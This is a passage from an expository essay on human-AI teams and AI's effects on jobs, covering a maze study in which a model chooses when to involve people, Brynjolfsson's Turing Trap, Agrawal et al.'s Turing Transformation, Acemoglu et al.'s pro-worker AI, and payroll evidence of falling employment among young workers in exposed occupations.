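Forecasting contests compare people and machines more directly. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares professional forecasters with AI systems on the same questions, and AI systems also compete with people in its Metaculus Cup. These contests don't test mixed teams against people or machines alone. By the arithmetic above, a mixed team gains most when people and AI systems are about equally accurate and make different errors. Once AI systems are much more accurate, people who insist on making the final decision will probably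 lower the team's accuracy, as they did in the hotel-review task.

A capable machine may instead decide when to involve the person. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, had language models and people share a maze in which either could reach the target. On each turn, the model moved its own marker or gave the move to the person. GPT 5.6 Sol always began by moving its own marker when its route was shorter than the person's or the same length. It turned to the person in 82.5% of the games in which the person's route was shorter. Involving the person only a little can therefore be a sensible way to divide the work.

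This is only a small demonstration, since the four human players were among the paper's authors and the mazes had 25 squares. The person also contributed a better position on the board rather than better judgement. The model had access to the whole maze while the person saw only part of it, and whenever a model gave the person the first move, it also recommended a direction.

### Contributions that the scores leave out

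The label "AI alone" is slightly misleading in the medical studies, because somebody had already examined the patient, ordered the tests and decided what to write down. Bentegeac and colleagues point out that their written cases contain selected information about a single diagnosis, whereas real records are fragmented and full of irrelevant detail. A doctor who notices that a patient is hiding how much they drink improves the diagnosis, but a test that begins with the finished case doesn't measure that contribution.

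People also decide what counts as a good result. A model may correctly predict that an operation will add six months to a patient's life, but the patient has to decide whether those months are worth the pain. Ferrario and colleagues add that a more accurate team can still weaken accountability or patients' trust. If a hospital harms someone, a person has to explain the decision and answer for it, and an accuracy score doesn't measure whether anyone can do that.

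The meta-analyses also have gaps. The 2024 analysis left out tasks that either the person or the AI can't do alone, although teams may be most useful for these. The 2026 analysis doesn't establish how working with AI affects learning, since a trainee who copies a correct diagnosis gets the same mark as one who has learned to make it. It also doesn't establish the effects on skill retention or the performance of whole organisations.

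## Does imitating people lead to replacing them?

If a machine does a job as well alone as with a person's help, an employer has little reason to keep paying the person. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that AI researchers build too many such machines because they aim to match human abilities. In the trap he describes, workers lose their economic power to the owners of machines, and with it the political power they would need to win it back.

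Brynjolfsson uses "human-like AI" to mean machines that can do what people already do, whether or not they do it in a human way. This is closer to "human-level AI", a term he avoids because it suggests that intelligence has a single scale. His argument depends on whether a machine can stand in for a person, which Jones and Bergen think the Turing test measures, and not on whether it makes human mistakes.

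### The Turing Trap

The argument has four premises:

- Machines that match human abilities substitute for workers.
- Substitution weakens workers' bargaining power.
- Augmentation would create more value than automation.
- Present incentives favour automation too much.

Brynjolfsson's main argument for the claim about substitution is that managers who can buy a machine to do a person's task will often replace the person. He accepts that whole jobs are hard to automate. In 2018 he and two colleagues analysed 950 occupations and found that machine learning could do some tasks in most of them but not every task in any of them. Language models can do far more than the systems of 2018, but most jobs still combine several different tasks.

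The claim about bargaining power depends on who holds useful knowledge. A bakery that needs a baker's skill has to bargain with the baker, because nobody can separate the skill from the person. If the bakery can put that skill into software, it can own, copy and sell the skill. Brynjolfsson also points out that the average real wages of Americans with only a high-school education fell over about forty years, while the number of millionaires and billionaires grew. He thinks changes in how technology is used were the biggest single cause, though he accepts that trade contributed.

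Brynjolfsson argues that if a government taxed the owners of machines and shared out the money, people whose work nobody needs would be in a weak position to keep the deal in force. He compares it to free trade, where economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners did not keep the bargain. This is a serious worry, but people without jobs could still vote, so the argument also depends on his claim that concentrated wealth tends to concentrate political power.

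To show that augmentation creates more value, he imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had unlimited pots, tunics and cart repairs, but no antibiotics or aeroplanes. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and about 60% of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. The example is less convincing if inventing is one of the automated jobs. A machine that did a scientist's work could produce new medicines while still replacing the scientist.

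Brynjolfsson describes three groups with reasons to prefer automation. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they already know these are possible and useful. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing process than to redesign the process, and wages are usually their largest cost. Lawmakers tax work more heavily than capital.

His tax example has two companies that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand workers and one with none. Both owe corporate tax, but only the company with workers generates payroll taxes and income tax on wages. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Owners can also postpone tax until they sell their assets, and heirs pay no tax on gains made before they inherited.

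This example exaggerates the difference. The company with workers generates more total income, since it pays wages on top of the same profit, so it would bring in more tax even under a neutral system. Comparing the two top rates also leaves out the 21% federal tax on corporate profits. If a company pays a top earner another $100, the government collects $37 in income tax. If it keeps the $100 as profit, the government collects $21 from the company and another $15.80 if the owners take the remaining $79 as a capital gain, for a total of about $37. Capital's tax advantage therefore comes mostly from payroll taxes, the rules on postponement and inheritance, and the low effective rates on equipment that Brynjolfsson also mentions.

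He has two other reasons to think the market produces too much automation. An employer who replaces workers doesn't pay for the harm that unemployment does to their families and towns. And a company that trains its workers may lose them to a competitor, so companies train too little.

### How automating one task can help other workers

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one person's task can raise the value of another person's skills. Their model has two tasks, each useless without the other. The first needs a rare skill, and most people can do the second.

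In one of their examples, from medicine, diagnosis is the rare skill and everyday care is the common one. Suppose each patient needs an hour of each, and treating a patient is worth $100. A doctor who does both tasks treats one patient in two hours and, if doctors are scarce, can demand up to the full $100. A nurse earns $60 for two hours of work elsewhere. If the doctor and nurse worked together, they could treat two patients in two hours, worth $200. But dividing the tasks between two parties wastes 40% of the value through poor coordination, so they would produce only $120, compared with $160 if they worked separately.

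Now suppose an AI can diagnose patients for 30% of the value produced. A nurse can then spend both hours on care and treat two patients. Poor coordination reduces the value from $200 to $120, and $84 remains after paying for the AI. If clinics compete for staff, nurses' pay rises from $60 to $84, while doctors' pay falls from as much as $100 to $84. With two nurses for every doctor, the three together earn $252 instead of at most $220, and their pay is more equal. Agrawal and colleagues call this a Turing Transformation.

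If every worker were already a doctor, there would be no nurses to benefit from the AI, and it would only push pay down. Clinics might not even have to buy it, because the threat of buying it would weaken the doctors' bargaining position. In the model, whether automation produces a trap or a transformation therefore depends partly on how many people lack the skill the machine replaces.

London taxi drivers, for example, used to study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps now let anyone with a phone find their way without that training. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but many more people could do the work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people now drive for Uber alone.

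In this reply, Agrawal and colleagues challenge the inference that substitution weakens workers' bargaining power. They accept that the machine replaces the doctor at diagnosis, but deny that workers as a group must lose. They don't dispute that augmentation can create more value, and they say little about whether incentives favour automation.

Part of the claim about bargaining power is also right. If the AI's owner has no competitors and raises its price from 30% to 50% of the value produced, the nurse is left with $60, the same as nursing pays elsewhere, and the doctor also falls to $60. The owner then takes the whole gain. Agrawal and colleagues say it is an open question whether AI companies will have this much market power. The nurse's gain also lasts only while care needs a person. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, accept that ride-hailing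 apps created many driving jobs, but point out that driverless taxis could now eliminate them.

### Five kinds of technological change

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five kinds of technological change, using examples mostly from electrical work.

| Kind | Example | Value of workers' skills |
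|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks better | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall |
| Capital-augmenting: an existing machine improves | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall |
| Automating: a machine takes over a task | A robot installs the cables | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling: less specialised workers do specialists' tasks | A clip-on sensor lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for specialists |
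| New-task-creating: people have to do something new | Buildings need fibre-optic networks, which someone has to plan and maintain | Rises |

A better tool can lower its users' pay by lowering the price of their work. If an electrician installs twice as much cable in a day but the price per metre falls by 60%, the day's work brings in 2 × 0.4 = 80% of what it did before.

Skills earn high pay only if they are both useful and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both protect lives, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while controllers train for years. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that only new tasks are unambiguously good for workers, because new tasks create demand for skills that few people have without taking away anyone's existing work.

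They imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One gives instructions so simple that anyone with a screwdriver can follow them, which destroys the value of the mechanics' training. Another helps mechanics solve harder problems, but also lets novices compete with experienced staff. The third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with almost no workers to displace. They concede that such cases are rare.

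Even "unambiguously" seems too strong. A technology that creates new tasks can still do harm by making old products obsolete. Cars, for example, created work for mechanics but put carriage makers out of work. New tasks also don't always need scarce skills. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs, most of them in warehouses and delivery, where workers need little training and earn low pay.

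### Would the market choose the wrong kind?

Acemoglu and colleagues think companies invest too little in pro-worker AI, though they admit their evidence is mostly anecdotal. One reason they give is that managers may automate to weaken trade unions or avoid sharing profits. Another is that AI companies have built their businesses around selling automation, and changing course would be expensive. They also say that many AI researchers see machines that surpass people at everything as the field's highest goal.

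The clearest case of market failure is when a company automates to avoid sharing profits with its workers. Suppose a company pays its workers $40 million a year, although they could earn only $25 million elsewhere. If it replaces them with machines that cost $30 million, the owners gain $10 million but the workers lose $15 million, so the economy is $5 million worse off. The company automates because the machines cost less than its wages, even though they cost more than the workers could earn elsewhere.

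In a 2026 response, Gans, who co-wrote *The Turing Transformation*, calls the definition of pro-worker AI paradoxical. If expertise is valuable because it is scarce, a tool that gives more people expertise should make it less valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues could answer that demand may grow faster than supply, as it might for spacecraft mechanics. But this answer works only until enough people have learned the skill, so the same technology can later stop being pro-worker.

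Gans's comparison with education is a stronger objection. Teaching everyone to read reduced the advantage of the few who already could, yet few people would call universal education bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues classify technology that levels expertise as ambiguous rather than harmful, so their definition doesn't commit them to opposing universal education. But if it doesn't count mass literacy as clearly pro-worker, it is a poor guide to what governments should support.

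Gans also doubts that anyone can predict which technologies will help. Acemoglu and colleagues hope that an AI assistant for teachers would lead schools to hire more teachers, but it might instead let less qualified people teach. Finally, Gans objects that policies such as encouraging competition and giving workers a voice have no obvious connection to a specific market failure. This is fair for several of the policies, but less so for tax reform, since a tax system that favours equipment over wages would distort firms' choice between equipment and workers.

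### Does the design decide the effect?

A machine can replace people without resembling them. Agrawal and colleagues tell the story of Almon Strowger, a nineteenth-century American undertaker who allegedly suspected a telephone operator of sending his customers' calls to her husband, a rival undertaker. Strowger invented a switch that connected calls automatically. It had no voice and didn't imitate an operator's reasoning, but it almost eliminated a job that had once employed more than 200,000 Americans.

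Technologies that extend human abilities can also increase inequality. Computers and the internet let people do things that nobody could do before, which is what Engelbart wanted, but Agrawal and colleagues argue that these technologies helped highly educated workers most and displaced many clerks, bookkeepers and factory workers. By contrast, in a call centre that Brynjolfsson himself studied with two colleagues, staff still spoke to customers, but an AI suggested what to say. The best staff already had this skill, and the AI helped the newest and least productive workers most.

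A human-like machine can also help people do their jobs. Food couriers in China often have to phone customers to get into a building, which puts couriers with hearing impairments at a disadvantage. In 2024 developers at one delivery platform added a chatbot that speaks for these couriers and turns the customer's replies into text. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the chatbot closed the gap in customer reviews between these couriers and others. It does what most people can do, yet it lets these couriers make better use of their experience.

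The same technology can also serve opposite purposes. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an app that guides cleaners with disabilities through their tasks with Amazon Flex, which hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two differ little technically, and say the difference is "intention rather than technology". Brynjolfsson similarly concedes that most technologies both replace and augment workers, depending on how people use them. He therefore wants broad incentives such as tax reform rather than official approval of particular designs. But this dependence on use also weakens the connection between imitating people and replacing them, since changing researchers' goals might not change what employers do with the results.

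### What has happened to jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models and divides them into five groups.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). There was no comparable gap among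 older workers. Companies mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay changed little.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated automation from augmentation using Anthropic's data on conversations with its Claude models, which show whether people mostly have Claude do a task for them or work on it with Claude. The table shows the difference in employment growth between occupations one standard deviation apart on each measure.

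| Age | More automating use | More complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 percentage points | +1.6 (could be chance) |
| 41–49 | −0.8 (could be chance) | +2.4 |

Data from later conversations gave similar results for automation. But for the youngest workers, the figure for complementary use became slightly negative, though again this could be chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces book learning more easily than experience, which would explain why young workers suffer most.

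This supports the view that how people use AI matters more than whether it resembles them. The same Claude models appear in both columns, so their resemblance to people can't by itself explain the difference. But the measure covers only conversations, rather than whole jobs. A nurse who hands a diagnosis to an AI and then treats the patient would add to the automation score, even though that nurse benefits in Agrawal and colleagues' model.

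### Other explanations

Critics offered other causes. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, while others blamed remote work or overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison of the most and least exposed occupations, adjusting for some of these factors.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
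|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (could be chance) |

Leaving out technology companies or computer occupations also made little difference. Education is the most important rival explanation, because adjusting for it halves the gap. The adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge universities teach. But it may also remove the effect of a separate problem, such as the pandemic's damage to students' education.

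Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well at the start of the pandemic, then lost ground. By November 2022 they were back to about their pre-pandemic position, and they kept falling behind for more than three years, so a return to normal can't explain the whole decline. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 2.2 percentage points in a large government survey and 13.2 in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the decline. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

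Surveys of workers are less alarming. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, while 6% had got a kind of job that didn't exist before AI and 9% had gained a promotion related to it. These answers fit the payroll data, which show few extra dismissals. But such a survey can't count jobs that companies never advertised, and people don't always know why they lost a job.

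In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the US government's monthly household survey to look for an effect of AI on graduates aged 22 to 25 in summer 2026. Their unemployment rate was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

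These results don't necessarily contradict the payroll data. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a care home reduces employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026) shows some movement of this kind among home health aides, where employment is growing faster for workers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones. To find out whether AI is pushing graduates into such jobs, researchers would need to follow the same people from university into work and compare their jobs and pay with those of earlier graduates.
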